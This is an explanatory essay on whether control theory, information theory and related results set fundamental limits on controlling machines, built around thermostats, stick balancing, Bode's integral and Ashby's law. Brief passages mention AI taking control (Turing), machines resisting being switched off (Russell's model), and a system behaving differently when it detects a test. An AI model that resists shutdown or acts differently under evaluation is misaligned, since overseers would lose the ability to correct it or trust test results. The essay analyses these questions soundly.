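# Whether There Are Fundamental Limits to How Much Control Can Be Placed on Machines

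## What it means to control a machine, and to design one

Control theory is the branch of engineering and mathematics that deals with making machines behave as people want, for example by holding a room at a set temperature, an aircraft level, or a chemical reactor below its danger point. Most of the field consists of working methods, but a smaller part consists of proofs that certain things are impossible whatever method an engineer tries. Information theory and computer science have added similar proofs. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use these results, along with other kinds of arguments, to claim that human control over machines is limited in principle. How far the claim holds depends a good deal on what "control" means and on which parts of the situation people are free to change.

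### A room and its thermostat

Engineers call the machine or process under control the plant, and they call whatever sets the plant's inputs the controller. In a heated room, the plant is the room with its heater, the input is the heater's power, and the controller is the thermostat. The room's state is everything about its present condition that affects what happens next. This includes the temperature of the walls as well as the air, because warm walls keep giving off heat. Cold weather is a disturbance, which is an influence on the plant that the controller can't change.

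Suppose the room loses 100 watts for every degree it is warmer than the air outside. When it is 5 °C outside, a heater fixed at 1,500 watts holds the room at 20 °C. This is open-loop control, in which someone works out the input beforehand and nothing measures the result. It works until the weather changes. At −5 °C outside, the same 1,500 watts leaves the room at 10 °C.

A thermostat uses feedback, or closes the loop, by measuring the temperature and setting the power accordingly. Most household thermostats switch the heater on and off, but a smoother kind might supply 1,500 watts plus 900 for each degree the room is below 20 °C. On the −5 °C day the room then settles at 19 °C, where the heater supplies the 2,400 watts that the room loses. Feedback has cut the error from ten degrees to one. In general, if the room loses *k* watts per degree and the controller adds *K* watts per degree of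 error, the error shrinks to *k*/(*k* + *K*) of its open-loop size. This factor is a simple case of what engineers call the sensitivity of the loop.

Raising *K* improves control only up to a point. A thermometer responds late, so a very strong correction keeps heating a room that is already warm enough, then stays off too long, and the temperature swings. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the companion site to Karl Åström and Richard Murray's textbook on feedback, lists this kind of instability among the drawbacks of feedback, along with the sensor noise that the loop carries into the plant. These drawbacks cannot be avoided entirely, because feedback loops obey a conservation law.

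### What counts as control

In the engineering sense, A controls B when A can bring B into the states A wants, and keep it there, by acting on B's inputs. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a very similar definition in *Elbow Room* (1984), in which A controls B if and only if A can drive B into any state A wants, out of the range of states normal for B. A British defence ethics training card, *What does "Meaningful Human Control" mean?*, starts from Dennett's definition. Because the definition covers only states normal for B, a driver who cannot make the car fly is still in control of it. The driver also doesn't need to control everything that acts on the car. Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, takes this point from Dennett and illustrates it with a footballer who scores from a free kick by allowing for the wind, or even using it, without controlling it.

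Control also depends on knowledge. In an example the training card takes from the ethicist Deane Baker, a person who does not know that a device has an off switch, because nobody labelled it, does not control the device, although another user who knows about the switch may. This knowledge also has to stay current. Dennett (2019) observed in a lecture that a remote drone pilot's control depends on a feedback loop that keeps showing the pilot what each push of the joystick did.

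Engineers use "controllable" in two technical senses, and a plant can meet one without meeting the other. In the 1960s Rudolf Kalman introduced state controllability, under which a plant is controllable if, for any target state, some input can take it there from its starting state, however badly it behaves on the way. In *A Procedure for SISO Controllability Analysis*, a paper on plants with a single input and a single output, Skogestad (1996) sees little practical importance in this property, as long as the inputs can affect any instability in the plant and the measurements can detect it. He cites Rosenbrock's remark that most industrial plants run quite satisfactorily without it. Skogestad prefers an older sense, in which a plant is controllable if some controller can keep its outputs within specified bounds, despite disturbances and changes in the plant, using the available inputs and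 measurements. This definition is better for questions of safety, because a reactor that melts on its way to the desired state could still satisfy Kalman's.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control much more widely, as "the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, and reliably achieve those goals". This excludes goals that would come about anyway, so nobody controls the sunrise, and success by luck, so a lottery winner did not control the draw. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues move away from the engineering definitions because governments and schoolteachers can be in control too, without valves or motors to act on. Their definition also shifts attention from the machine to what people want from the world. On this account, people can lose control without any machine gaining it, as when fake evidence made with AI overwhelms a court, and they can keep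 control of what they care about without directly controlling every AI system.

Some social theorists, by contrast, deny that anyone controls a complex system from outside. Watson and Brezovec, whom Chin and colleagues discuss, hold that outsiders can only "perturb" such a system, and recommend shaping its conditions instead of issuing commands. Chin and colleagues reply that shaping conditions to reach a goal reliably is already a form of control, if an imperfect one, which seems right. But their own definition of control is awkward for studying limits because it covers only attainable goals. Under that definition, proving that a goal is unattainable excludes the goal but doesn't establish a limit on control. Theorems about limits are easier to state in the engineering sense, where someone fixes the goal first and then asks whether any controller can meet it.

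### A ball on a dome and a ball in a bowl

A small ball can in principle balance on top of a smooth dome, but any tiny displacement *x* grows. Near the top, if the ball slides without friction, its acceleration is *p*²*x*, where *p* is the square root of *g*/*R*, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *R* is the dome's radius. The displacement soon grows like *e* to the power *pt*, and engineers call the rate *p* an unstable pole. For a dome with a radius of one metre, *p* is about 3.1 per second, and a ball released one millimetre off centre is ten centimetres off after about 1.7 seconds. To keep the ball on top, a controller must keep measuring its position and pushing it back.

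If we turn the dome over to make a bowl, the acceleration becomes −*p*²*x*. The ball rolls back towards the middle and a little friction brings it to rest, without anyone measuring or pushing it. Keeping the ball on the dome is control, while choosing the bowl is design, which means choosing a machine's structure, program or training so that it tends to behave as wanted before anyone steers it. The bowl's drawback is that anyone who wants the ball somewhere other than the bottom must hold it up against the slope.

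Under Skogestad's definition, whether an acceptable controller exists is a property of the plant alone, so only redesigning the plant can change it. Possible redesigns include different equipment, relocated sensors and actuators, extra measurements, and tanks that smooth out disturbances.

Control and design overlap, because somebody designs every controller, and once installed it is part of the machine. FBSwiki lists modifying a system's natural dynamics among the main uses of feedback. If an engineer builds a camera and a motor into the dome and seals everything in a box, the ball will sit at the centre much as it would in a bowl. The user has a stable machine, though to the engineer it is an unstable one that a controller keeps correcting. Cutting the power would distinguish the box from a bowl. Skogestad's list of redesigns includes changes to the existing lower levels of control and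 to the control objectives, while admitting that both labels are debatable.

A workable convention is to treat whatever is fixed at the moment of steering as the plant, and whatever someone settled earlier as design. Training a learned model (a program whose behaviour comes from training on data) is then design, while watching, correcting or interrupting the trained model is control. A designer may not foresee what the machine will do. The mathematician Norbert Wiener pointed out that a game-playing program can learn to beat its own designer, an argument retold in the essay *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*. The program needs only knowable legal moves, a clear way of scoring them, and the ability to adjust its play towards higher scores.

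### Three claims that people run together

The statement that "machines cannot be controlled" can mean any of these:

- Nobody can control any machine completely.
- Some machines are beyond anyone's power to control well enough to be safe.
- Nobody can control any sufficiently advanced AI.

Complete control of a machine is almost certainly impossible, but not much follows from that. Every sensor has some error and every actuator some maximum force. The philosophical paper *The contours of control* treats control as a matter of degree. An agent has more control the more often it comes within a given distance of what it intended, across a large and well-chosen set of circumstances. Complete control would mean achieving exactly what was intended every time, in every circumstance. No thermostat does that, but an error of a tenth of a degree doesn't matter to the people in the room. Under the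 defence training card, too, control can be meaningful without being absolute, so long as the things that interfere with it are not routine or expected.

One real example is enough to show that some machines are beyond safe control, but the example must specify a tolerance and a controller. For a bead on a dome with a radius of one centimetre, *p* is about 31 per second, so a small displacement grows more than two hundredfold during a human reaction time of a fifth of a second. No one can keep that bead in place by hand, but a fast enough motor and camera might. The usual response to such a machine is to give it a better controller, redesign it, or not build it.

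The claim about advanced AI is far stronger than either of the others, because it covers every possible design, including those nobody has thought of. Alan Turing expected something like it, saying in a 1951 radio talk that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". The computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes the line in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* and responds by proposing machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from what people do. In a simple mathematical model, such a machine has no incentive to resist a person who wants to switch it off. The model doesn't show that anyone can build a capable system that fits it. But one working design would be enough to refute the universal claim, while the failure of a particular design would not prove it.

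The strong claim therefore doesn't follow from the weak one without extra premises. To show that incomplete control is dangerous, one must show that the remaining errors are large or harmful enough to matter. Extending the conclusion from some machines to all advanced AI also requires showing that no choice of design removes the danger.

### What makes a limit fundamental

A limit is fundamental when it holds for every possible controller under stated assumptions, not only for those people have built so far. The heated room has such a limit. Suppose the heater gives at most 2,000 watts. Holding the room at 20 °C when it is −5 °C outside takes 2,500 watts, so no thermostat, person or computer controlling the heater can do it. The heat balance shows that the room settles at 15 °C at best, whatever controls the heater.

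Testing controllers one at a time could not have established this. Skogestad criticizes the common practice of judging a plant by simulating it with one particular controller, because the engineer then "never really knows" whether a result comes from the plant or from the choices made for the simulation. Skogestad also distinguishes a true delay from a slow response. If a change in the input takes *θ* seconds to reach the measurement, feedback cannot be effective at frequencies much above 1/*θ* radians per second, and no controller can remove the delay. A plant that responds slowly but has no true delay limits ordinary controllers in a similar way. In theory, however, a controller with unlimited input and an exact model could cancel the slowness, so Skogestad does not count this limit as fundamental.

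A fundamental limit is not necessarily permanent, because it rests on assumptions about the machine, the controller and the goal that somebody may be able to change. Better insulation that cuts the heat loss to 80 watts per degree would let the 2,000-watt heater hold 20 °C, and someone content with 15 °C doesn't need the improvement. A controller with a weather forecast could heat the walls in advance and keep the room warm through a short cold spell, though not a long one. W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, which requires a controller to have enough different responses for the disturbances it must cancel, also depends on a particular set of disturbances and a particular standard of success. Some assumptions, such as the finite speed of signals, are very hard to escape, while others depend only on somebody's choice of heater.

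### What each kind of evidence can show

Only a theorem can rule out every possible controller, but whether its assumptions fit a particular machine cannot be checked by mathematics alone. If a pilot or a computer keeps an unstable aircraft in the air in a test, that disproves any claim that it is impossible under those conditions. If they fail, the cause may be a poor controller, and the test alone is not enough to tell whether a better one would have succeeded.

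Accident reports record how people lost control of real machines, often with details a theorist would be unlikely to include, such as a misleading instrument or a tired crew. They are good evidence that a kind of failure happens, but they can't reliably show how often, because people don't write accident reports when nothing goes wrong. Investigators can seldom show that every possible controller would have failed in the same situation, although a calculation on the recorded data sometimes comes close.

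Experiments on learned models resemble tests, but are harder because researchers usually cannot predict the model's behaviour from a written set of rules and have to sample it. They can measure how often a particular model disobeys an instruction under chosen conditions, and whether a change in training lowers that rate. Even if the trials are independent and typical of later use, seeing no disobedience in a thousand of them is compatible with a true rate of about three in a thousand, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. If the system behaves differently when it detects a test, the result may be much weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

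## Limits of feedback for an unstable machine

The thermostat in the heated room cut an error of ten degrees to one, but only because the cold weather lasted long enough for the room to settle. Against a draught that comes and goes every few minutes, the same thermostat reduces the error less and may even increase it. To see how a loop responds to slow and fast disturbances, engineers break a disturbance into sine waves of different frequencies and follow each wave separately. They measure frequency in radians per second, and one cycle per second is about 6.3 radians per second.

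### What a loop does to a disturbance

An engineer can measure a feedback loop by cutting it at one point, sending in a sine wave, and recording the correction that comes back after the wave has passed through the controller, the plant and the sensor. The ratio of the correction to the original wave is the loop response, *L*. If a disturbance alone would push the output off target by *d*, and an error *e* remains once the loop is working, the correction is *Le*. Then *e* = *d* − *Le*, which rearranges to *e* = *d*/(1 + *L*), so the loop multiplies the disturbance by the sensitivity *S* = 1/(1 + *L*). In the heated room, *L* for steady weather is 900/100 = 9, so *S* is one tenth.

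At higher frequencies the correction arrives late, and *L* becomes a complex number that represents both the correction's delay and its size. A correction that is half a cycle late pushes in the same direction as the disturbance, which makes *L* negative. If *L* is −0.5, *S* is 2 and the loop doubles the disturbance. If *L* is −1, the loop oscillates indefinitely.

Since 1/|*S*| is the distance between *L* and −1, a high peak in *S* also means that a small error in the engineer's model could leave the real loop unstable. *What's New is What's Old*, a paper by Ruth, Lebsock and Dennehy on tuning spacecraft controllers, gives 1.33 to 2 as the typical upper limit on the peak.

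### Bode's integral

Hendrik Bode of Bell Telephone Laboratories found the basic constraint on *S* while working on feedback amplifiers, and published it in *Network Analysis and Feedback Amplifier Design* (1945). If nothing in the loop is unstable by itself, then

∫ ln|*S*| d*ω* = 0,

where the integral runs over all frequencies *ω* from zero to infinity. The logarithm is negative where feedback shrinks disturbances and positive where feedback enlarges them, so the two areas must cancel. Suppose a controller halves every disturbance between 0 and 10 radians per second. That gains an area of 10 × ln 2, or about 6.9. The same loop must then lose 6.9 elsewhere, perhaps by doubling disturbances over another band 10 wide, or by enlarging them by 41 per cent over a band 20 wide.

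The reason is a relation between the size of a response and its delay, which Bode derived in 1937. Bechhoefer explains in *Kramers-Kronig, Bode, and the meaning of zero* (2011) that a response that falls off with frequency *ω* as 1/*ω* lags by at least about a quarter of a cycle, and one that falls off as 1/*ω*² lags by at least about half a cycle. Real feedback loops respond less to faster disturbances, and in most of them the response eventually falls at least as steeply as 1/*ω*². Their corrections to fast disturbances are therefore small, but they arrive about half a cycle late and add to the error. Raising the controller's gain improves the correction of slow disturbances but also enlarges these mistimed corrections.

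For an unstable machine the total is worse than zero. It becomes

∫ ln|*S*| d*ω* = π × (the sum of the unstable poles),

so that on average the loop enlarges disturbances more than it shrinks them, whoever designs the controller. (If a pole is complex, only its real part counts, and an unstable pole inside the controller counts too.) The extra term comes from the machine's own growth rate *p*. The formula for *S* also covers disturbances that grow like *e* to the power *st*. At *s* = *p* the plant's response is infinite, so *L* is infinite and *S* is zero. Forcing *S* through zero at that point fixes how much area it must have elsewhere.

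The control theorists Freudenberg and Looze presented this extension at a 1983 conference in San Antonio, and *Right half plane poles and zeros and design tradeoffs in feedback systems* (1985) is their journal article on such constraints. Gunter Stein, a Honeywell engineer who attended the conference, remembered someone pointing out that the result was just a version of Jensen's theorem, long known to mathematicians. Stein didn't think this made the result less valuable, and he centred his 1989 lecture *Respect the Unstable*, published as Stein (2003), on the integral.

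Stein complained that control engineers had come to value abstract mathematics more than its physical consequences. Their design software minimised *S* in one band without showing where it had increased in others. Stein compared the conserved area to dirt, which a ditch digger can move but never get rid of. Karl Åström later recalled young researchers saying after the lecture that they had thought only controllability and observability mattered. A balanced stick of any length is controllable in Kalman's sense, even one far too short for anyone to balance.

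### What the integral assumes

In *Principles of feedback design*, Chen states the theorem for a loop that has one input and one output, obeys linear equations that do not change with time, and is stable once closed, with *L* falling at least as fast as 1/*ω*² at high frequencies.

The last condition is important. Ruth and colleagues give the version for a loop whose gain falls only as 1/*ω*, in which the total drops by π/2 times the limit of *sL* at high frequency. The thermostat would be a loop of this kind if its thermometer and heater acted instantly, and it would then reduce disturbances at every frequency. Any lag in the thermometer or the heater makes the gain fall faster, so the loop again amplifies disturbances at some frequencies.

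The theorem assumes linearity, but a smooth machine behaves almost linearly when it stays close to its target. For small deviations, the theorem therefore applies to a trained neural network used as a controller, provided that the network's behaviour is smooth and its training has stopped. It does not apply to a controller that keeps adapting while it runs. It applies to an AI model as the plant only if someone can first identify a measurable quantity that responds roughly linearly to corrections.

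Under these conditions, the trade-off is easy to find in practice. In a model of a satellite's reaction wheel, Ruth and colleagues raised the controller's bandwidth from 0.5 to 1.5 times its nominal value, and the peak of *S* rose from 1.34 to 3.29. They also describe SORCE, a satellite for measuring solar radiation, whose engineers at one stage set the bandwidth as high as the customary stability margins allowed. Noise from the star trackers then fell in the frequency band that the loop amplified and became the main source of pointing error. Halving the bandwidth made the satellite point more accurately.

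### Whether the cost can be spread thinly

Some theorists argued that the integral was not really restrictive, because it fixes an area but not a height, and the area can be spread over an unlimited range of frequencies. A designer with 6.9 units could spread them across a band 7,000 radians per second wide, where the sensitivity would be about 1.001, too close to 1 to notice.

Stein replied that a layer this thin needs extraordinary precision. To hold *S* at 1.001, the designer must hold the size of 1 + *L* at 0.999 across the whole band. The loop response must therefore die away along one exact curve, at frequencies where nobody knows what the machine does. Structures flex, digital controllers sample at limited rates, and actuators have limited power, so each machine has an available bandwidth, *Ω*ₐ, beyond which the engineer can promise only that the loop response falls off quickly. Above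 *Ω*ₐ, *S* is close to 1 and contributes almost no area, so the required area has to fit below *Ω*ₐ.

If the designer spreads the cost as evenly as possible, *S* has the same value all the way from zero to *Ω*ₐ, and *Ω*ₐ ln *S* = π*p*. The smallest even sensitivity is therefore

*S* = exp(π*p*/*Ω*ₐ).

Any controller that does better than this at some frequencies must do worse at others. Stein's rule of thumb for aircraft is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the unstable pole. A ratio of ten gives a sensitivity of about 1.4.

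The theorem gives the area, but the hardware limits the bandwidth *Ω*ₐ. A stiffer structure or a faster actuator raises *Ω*ₐ and lowers the floor, while a better control method on the same hardware does neither.

### Balancing a stick

A stick balanced on the palm is the standard example. If all its mass is at the top, its unstable pole is *p* = √(*g*/*ℓ*), where *ℓ* is its length, so a shorter stick topples faster. The stick topples at the same rate as a ball rolls off a frictionless dome of radius *ℓ*. Stein estimates from studies of pilots and other human operators that a person's available bandwidth is roughly 10 to 15 radians per second.

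The table uses 12, and its last column is for a uniform stick. Leong and Doyle (2016) note in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* that such a stick behaves like a mass concentrated at two thirds of its length.

| Length | *p*, mass at the top (per second) | Smallest even *S*, mass at the top | Smallest even *S*, uniform stick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 m | 3.1 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
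| 50 cm | 4.4 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| 25 cm | 6.3 | 5.2 | 7.5 |

Even the one-metre stick is outside the range that engineers normally accept. At a sensitivity of 5.2, *L* comes within 0.19 of −1, so fairly small lapses in timing or force are enough to drop the stick. The figures depend heavily on the bandwidth. For the 25 cm stick with its mass at the top, the sensitivity is 7.2 at 10 radians per second and 3.7 at 15. But it is easy to check with a broom handle and a pencil that shorter sticks are harder to balance.

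Weight makes little difference to how hard an object is to balance. Leong and Doyle calculated that a 20 kg gym bar is no harder to balance than a light stick, although it is much more tiring to hold up.

### Delay and badly placed sensors

Delay adds a further limit, because an error keeps growing while a signal is on its way. After a delay of *τ* seconds, the error is *e* to the power *pτ* times as large. Leong and Doyle prove that, with any linear controller, the loop multiplies measurement noise by at least this same factor at some frequency. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and the mass at the top, the factor is about 2.6 for a one-metre stick and 6.5 for a 25 cm one.

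The bound also depends on where the sensor points. Suppose a person balancing a stick with its mass at the top watches only a spot halfway up. The stick can topple about that spot while the spot stays still, so the person gets no warning. Engineers call this blind spot a right-half-plane zero. In Leong and Doyle's formula, it multiplies the bound by (*p* + *q*)/|*p* − *q*|, where *q* is the rate at which the unseen toppling grows. For the halfway point of a light stick, the factor is about 5.8, whatever the stick's length. Watching the top removes this factor. Leong and Doyle suggest trying to balance a stick while wearing a cap whose brim hides the upper part of the stick.

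Ruth and colleagues turn these effects into rules that the closed-loop bandwidth should be more than twice the unstable pole *p*, less than half the slowest right-half-plane zero, and less than 1/*τ*. The first and last of these require *pτ* to be below one half. People balancing sticks routinely exceed that limit, so control is still possible beyond it, though less comfortable.

### Experiments on people

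In *Virtual stick balancing*, Kovacs, Milton and Insperger (2019) tested the effect of delay directly. They asked 27 people to balance a simulated stick on a screen with a computer mouse. The equipment took 122 milliseconds to respond. The people took about 270, estimated from how soon they reacted when the stick reappeared after vanishing for half a second. The experimenters then added up to 300 milliseconds of delay, in steps of 50. At each delay, they looked for the shortest stick that a person could keep within 20 degrees of vertical for 20 seconds in at least one of five attempts.

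That length grew roughly as the square of the total delay, with a good fit (*R*² above 0.85) for 21 of the 27 people. Because *p* varies as one over the square root of the length, this means each person failed at about the same value of *pτ*, the quantity in Leong and Doyle's bound. This is decent evidence that delay was the main handicap. It is weaker evidence of how people balance, because *gτ*² is the only length that gravity and delay can form, and many different controllers would produce the same law.

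A simple controller that pushes in proportion to a stick's tilt and speed of tilting, both sensed after a delay τ, cannot balance a uniform stick shorter than ¾*gτ*², where *g* is gravitational acceleration. All 27 novices needed a longer stick. *Control at stability's edge minimizes energetic costs* (Milton, Meyer and colleagues, 2016) reports that seated experts with a delay of 0.23 seconds could balance a 32 cm stick for four minutes, although the formula gives a minimum of 39 cm for that delay.

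In *Stick balancing with feedback delay, sensory dead zone, acceleration and jerk limitation*, Insperger and Milton (2017) take this as a sign that experts predict where the stick will be by the time their hand moves. Their simulated predictor balanced a stick only 6 cm long, even with realistic limits on the hand's movement and no ability to sense tilts under 0.8 degrees. So the 39 cm limit applies to one class of controller and is not fundamental.

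Leong and Doyle's bound is harder to avoid because it already takes prediction into account. With a delay of 0.23 seconds, the worst-case noise amplification is at least 4.8 for a uniform 32 cm stick and about 37 for a 6 cm one. The simulation left out random errors of perception and assumed a perfect internal model, which probably explains most of the gap between 6 cm and the shortest stick people can balance.

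It is less clear whether people generally predict in this way. *Controlling stick balancing on a linear track* (Nagy, Milton and Insperger, 2023) studied 31 people balancing a 90 cm stick and found that plain delayed feedback matched their movements better than prediction did. Balancing a stick that long doesn't require prediction, so the two findings are compatible.

### Actuators of limited strength or speed

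Everything so far assumes that the actuator can push as hard and as fast as the controller requires. Suppose instead that a deviation *x* grows as d*x*/d*t* = *px* + *u*, where the correction *u* must stay between −*U* and *U*. If *x* is greater than *U*/*p*, then d*x*/d*t* ≥ *px* − *U* > 0, and *x* keeps growing whatever the controller does.

This argument is much shorter than Bode's and in one respect stronger, because it covers every controller, including nonlinear ones, ones that learn, and ones with perfect knowledge of the machine. Good foresight may keep the machine from reaching the point of no return, but it can't bring the machine back once it has passed that point. Stein makes the same point by saying that a loop containing an unstable component is only locally stable.

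A limit on how fast the control input *u* can change has a similar effect. If *u* starts at zero and can change by at most *R* per second, the point of no return is *x* = *R*/*p*². Doubling the rate of divergence *p* then cuts the recoverable range to a quarter, compared with half under a limit on strength.

Both reach and strength limit how well a person can balance a pole. *Pole balancing on the fingertip*, a study of how such poles fall, estimates that one person could recover from a tilt of up to about 10 degrees and another from up to about 20. A seated person also loses the pole when their arm is fully extended or their fingertip hits their chest.

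A machine can approach this boundary with very little warning. Stein simulated a controller for the X-29, an unstable research aircraft, with limits on how fast its control surfaces could move. Small commands produced the response that linear theory predicts. But once a command was large enough to reach the rate limit, making it slightly larger caused the simulated aircraft to diverge.

Stein also connects rate limits with Bode's integral. An actuator with a limited speed cannot follow large, rapid commands, so the available bandwidth shrinks when the movements are large. In discussing a crash of the Gripen fighter, Stein suggests that engineers can design for the smaller bandwidth from the start, but the loop then has worse sensitivity all the time.

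An unstable machine also depends on its controller continuing to work. Stein estimates that even the best electronic equipment fails about once every 1,000 to 10,000 operating hours, which is far too often for an aircraft that cannot fly without it. The usual remedy is to install several copies and use the majority output. Three copies can survive one failure and five can survive two. Voting doesn't help with a design error that all the copies share, because they all produce the same wrong output.

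## Limits set by what the controller knows

If three identical controllers vote on every output, all three are still limited by what their designer did not know. The designer may not know which disturbances will occur, what state the machine is in at a given moment, or how the machine will respond to its inputs. Mathematicians have proved limits on control for each kind of ignorance. Most of these limits are expressed in numbers of possibilities or bits of information, whereas Bode's integral is an area over frequency.

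### Ashby's law of requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist who helped to found cybernetics, introduced his law in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) as a game for two players. D, who stands for the disturbance, picks a row of a table. R, the regulator, sees which row it is and picks a column. The letter where they cross is the outcome. *Ashby Ch 11 — Requisite Variety*, a modern rewrite of the chapter, has this table:

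| | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance 1 | b | a | c |
| Disturbance 2 | a | c | b |
| Disturbance 3 | c | b | a |

If R wants the outcome to be *a*, R answers 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ, and wins every time. R could force *b* or *c* just as easily. But if R loses γ, disturbance 3 leads to *b* or *c* whatever R does. With only α left, D alone decides the outcome.

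The proof depends on no letter appearing twice in a column. If R gives the same response to two different disturbances, two different outcomes follow. To keep the outcome constant, R therefore needs a different column for every row, and if there are fewer columns than rows, a second outcome is unavoidable. With *r* disturbances and *c* responses, there must be at least *r*/*c* different outcomes. With three disturbances and two responses, *r*/*c* is 1.5, so there must be at least two outcomes. Ashby summarized this limit as "only variety can destroy variety". On a logarithmic scale, the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the responses.

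Ashby pointed out that no new device could overturn the law, because it is a fact about how letters can fill a table. It applies in that form to a real machine only if no outcome repeats within a column of the machine's table, and many tables have such repeats. Thick walls, for example, keep the indoor temperature nearly the same across a range of gusts without anyone responding. Ashby allowed for this by showing that if each outcome can appear *k* times in a column, the minimum variety of outcomes falls by log *k*, a term that *The Law of Requisite Variety* attributes to buffering. Adding insulation or a storage tank changes the table so that the regulator needs fewer responses.

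How the responses are counted also matters. A household thermostat has only two, on and off, yet it copes with far more than two kinds of weather, partly because of buffering and partly because it acts repeatedly. Sixty decisions in an hour allow 2⁶⁰ different sequences. It is usually more sensible to count per second, as in one of Ashby's exercises. A ship's telegraph can order one of nine engine speeds every five seconds, and its wheel can take one of fifty positions each second. Together they carry about 6.3 bits a second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Since these controls are normally enough, the gusts, traffic and shoals that threaten the ship normally amount to no more than 6.3 bits a second.

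### Whether a good regulator must contain a model

To win every round of the game, R needs something like a list matching each disturbance to a response. Conant and Ashby (1970) argued in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* that regulators in general need this, and must therefore model the system they regulate.

In Conant and Ashby's theorem, the system's possible states have fixed probabilities, and the regulator chooses a response *r* to the current state *s*, perhaps partly at random. Together *s* and *r* determine the outcome. The best regulators make the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits by the formula *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, summed over the probabilities *p* of the possible outcomes. It is zero for a certainty and one bit for a fair coin. The theorem is that the simplest of the best regulators always gives the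 same response to the same state, so *r* = *h*(*s*) for some function *h*. Conant and Ashby count any such regulator as a model of the system.

To prove this, suppose that the best regulator sometimes responds to a state with *r*₁ and sometimes with *r*₂, and that these lead to different outcomes. Shifting a little probability from the less likely outcome to the more likely one would lower the entropy, so the regulator was not the best. All its responses to a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can always use the same one without raising the entropy.

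This result is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. *h* can be constant. A closed stopcock holds the flow of water at zero whatever the pressure in the main, so by this definition it is a model of the main. A heater that keeps a room at exactly 45 °C has a perfectly predictable outcome, so low entropy isn't the same as success either. The most serious gap is that the regulator in the proof responds directly to the state *s*. Real controllers have to infer the state from incomplete measurements, which is where a model would be most useful. Conant and Ashby conceded that some regulators that are not models do equally well, though they considered these needlessly complex.

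Later writers have tried to prove something closer to the title. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth considers a regulator that sees partial evidence about the system, stores something in memory, and only then learns which of many tasks it must perform. If the tasks are varied enough, the smallest memory that allows the best performance on all of them holds the probability of every state of the system, given the evidence. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a related result in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), for agents that must keep performing well when their environment changes in many ways. Nathaniel Virgo and colleagues (2025) showed that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs that it updates, but this is the observer's interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial.

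The first two repairs suggest that a regulator needs a model when it has to do many things, or one thing in many circumstances. A regulator with a single fixed job may need very little of one. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved a narrower result, the internal model principle, for linear systems in 1976. It states that a controller must contain a copy of the process that generates a lasting disturbance if it is to cancel that disturbance exactly and continue to do so when the plant's parameters shift slightly. For steady cold weather, the copy is just a running total of past errors. A thermostat that acts on this total would remove the last degree of error that the proportional thermostat leaves.

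Conant and Ashby also distinguished regulators that respond to errors from those that respond to the causes of errors, a distinction that has held up better than their theorem. A regulator that responds only to errors can never remove them completely. For example, a centre in a cow's brain makes the body generate more heat only after the blood has cooled. But when ice-cold air blows past the cow, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold.

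### Bits gathered and entropy removed

Ashby also proved the law of requisite variety in terms of entropy, and his algebra implies a stricter limit than the usual statement of the law. The regulator can reduce the entropy of the outcome by at most the mutual information between its responses and the disturbance, which is the number of bits that knowing one gives about the other. Having many responses therefore does not help unless the regulator matches them to the disturbance.

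Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd removed the requirement about repeated outcomes. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), proved that

Δ*H*(closed) ≤ Δ*H*(open) + *I*(*X*; *C*).

The entropy that a feedback controller removes from a system, Δ*H*(closed), is at most Δ*H*(open) + *I*(*X*; *C*), where Δ*H*(open) is the most that any action can remove without a measurement and *I*(*X*; *C*) is the mutual information between the system's state *X* and the controller's state *C*. Each bit of information that the controller has about the system therefore lets it remove at most one extra bit of entropy.

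Their example is a system that is equally likely to be in state 0 or state 1, so its entropy is one bit. The controller can either leave the state alone or flip it. Without a measurement, neither action reduces the entropy, because both leave the two states equally likely. With a perfect sensor, the controller flips the state only when it is 1. The system then always ends at 0, so one bit of information has removed one bit of entropy.

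If the sensor is wrong a tenth of the time, the system ends in state 1 in a tenth of cases, which leaves an entropy of 0.47 bits. The sensor supplies 0.53 bits of information, and the controller removes 0.53 bits of entropy. If the sensor is wrong half the time, it supplies no information, so the controller can't remove any entropy. A sensor that is always wrong is as informative as a perfect one, and the controller again removes the whole bit, but it leaves the system in state 1 every time. Removing entropy is therefore only part of control, because someone still has to check that the system ends up in the right state.

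The proof treats feedback as a choice among open-loop actions. After the measurement, the controller's uncertainty about the state is *H*(*X*) − *I*(*X*; *C*). The controller then applies one action, which can reduce that uncertainty by at most Δ*H*(open). An observer who doesn't know the measurement is at least as uncertain about the final state as the controller is.

The longer paper by Touchette and Lloyd, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, makes explicit that Δ*H*(open) is the largest reduction from any starting distribution, including ones quite unlike the actual one. Suppose a system is equally likely to be in any of four states. One action merges the first two states into a target state and keeps the other two separate, and another merges the last two into the same target and keeps the first two separate. Without a sensor, either action removes half a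 bit. A one-bit sensor that shows which pair the system is in lets the controller send every state to the target, removing both bits. Δ*H*(open) and the sensor's one bit add up to two bits only because Δ*H*(open) is one bit here, which is what the right action removes once the controller knows the pair.

A chaotic system increases uncertainty about its own state, because nearby states spread apart at every step. If they spread by a factor of 2^*λ* on average, the uncertainty grows by *λ* bits per step. Touchette and Lloyd applied their bound to the logistic map, a simple chaotic equation, in a case where every available action makes nearby states spread apart. To hold the system in a small region, the controller must gather at least *λ* bits per step, where *λ* is the smallest value among those actions.

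### How many bits an unstable machine needs

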